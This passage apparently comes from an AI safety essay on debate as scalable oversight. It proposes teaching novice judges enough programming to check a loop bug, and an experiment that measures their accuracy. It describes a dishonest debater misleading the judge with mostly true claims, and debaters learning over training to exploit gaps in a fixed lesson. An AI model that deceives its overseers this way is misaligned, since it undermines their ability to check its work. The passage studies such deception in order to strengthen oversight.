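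In the debate, the dishonest side says that positions start at 0, so the third price is at position 2. It adds that when n is 3, position 2 is n − 1, and that the loop correctly runs up to n − 1. To a beginner this sounds like expert knowledge, and most of it is true. The flaw is in the phrase "up to", because the loop stops before it reaches n − 1.

The honest side proposes a test with prices 5, 2, 4 and 9, and n = 3, so the total should be 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. Because the judge's score was good but not excellent, she receives a table with the first row filled in and completes the rest.

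| i | Is i less than n − 1? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 < 2, yes | 5 |
| 1 | 1 < 2, yes | 7 |
| 2 | 2 < 2, no, so the loop stops | 7 |

She gets 7 instead of 11 and rules that the program is faulty. She no longer has to decide which debater sounds more like a programmer. A judge who already knew some programming would probably see the error without the table and might find the table distracting.

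After a good lesson, the judge could check the five-line program with little help from a debate. Debaters would be more useful on a 500-line program, because the honest one could point to the loop that matters and the judge would need only enough skill to check that loop.

### Cost, false confidence and deep subjects

All this takes time. In Schwartz and Bransford's experiment, students spent 110 minutes on four concepts, and a week later even the most successful group made fewer than half of the possible predictions. Preparation takes less time per verdict if a judge stays with one subject. For example, 90 minutes of preparation adds only two minutes per debate if she then decides 45 debates on similar programs. But she will learn from those debates and may soon find the support redundant, so she would need new tests along the way.

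A lesson may also make the judge overconfident. Plain explanations can make laypeople trust their own judgement more, and reaching a pass mark might add to that confidence. Practice with known answers should partly counteract this by showing the judge her mistakes. Developers can check this by comparing her stated probabilities with her results. If she is right in only 70% of the cases where she reports 90%, the lesson has left her overconfident.

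The most serious objection is that no short lesson can teach some skills, such as recognising a suspicious shadow on a scan. If the practice set is good, most novices will fail it and the protocol will send the question to a radiologist. That avoids a bad verdict but doesn't extend oversight beyond what specialists can already do. Nobody can write a practice set with known answers for questions that specialists can't answer either. Developers would have to use easier questions from the same field, and a judge who passes those may still fail on the hard ones.

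Whoever chooses the lesson partly controls the verdict. A judge taught about `<` and `<=` will look for errors at the ends of loops and may overlook one in the calculation of the price. Over many rounds of training, debaters could learn what a fixed lesson leaves out and base their arguments on it. Developers would have to keep adding the debaters' latest successful falsehoods to the practice set, which requires someone who can identify them.

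### How to test it

An experiment could vary both prior knowledge and staging. Researchers would recruit people who have never programmed and people who have taken one or two programming courses. Half of each group would go through the pretest, lesson and practice. The other half would spend the same time reading about an unrelated subject and practising the debate format on short stories. Everyone would then judge the same 40 debates about 40 programs, 20 that work and 20 that contain an error.

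The outcome would be each judge's d′, which is the z-score of their acceptance rate for working programs minus the z-score of their acceptance rate for faulty ones. Z-scores are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers commonly add half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts for each type of program. If the lesson raised novices' acceptance rate for working programs from 70% to 80% and lowered it for faulty ones from 50% to 30%, d′ would rise from 0.52 to 1.37.

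If the expertise reversal effect extends to judges, staging should raise d′ among novices and raise it less, or lower it, among people who can program. If the effects were as large as in the 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal, about 36 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting this interaction at the 5% level. If staging helped novices by half a standard deviation and made no difference to people who can program, each group would need about 125 people for the same chance.

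Every judge in this experiment should give a verdict, because if low-scoring judges dropped out after the lesson but not in the comparison group, the lesson group's average accuracy would rise even if the lesson taught nothing. Researchers could apply the cut-off afterwards to see how well practice scores predict verdicts.

Another group could take the lesson and then judge the programs without a debate, to show whether debate still helps a judge who has some skill. A further group could take its lesson from the dishonest debater, to measure how much damage a slanted lesson does. The debaters would also have to lie competently, unlike those in the pilots with non-programmers at New York University.
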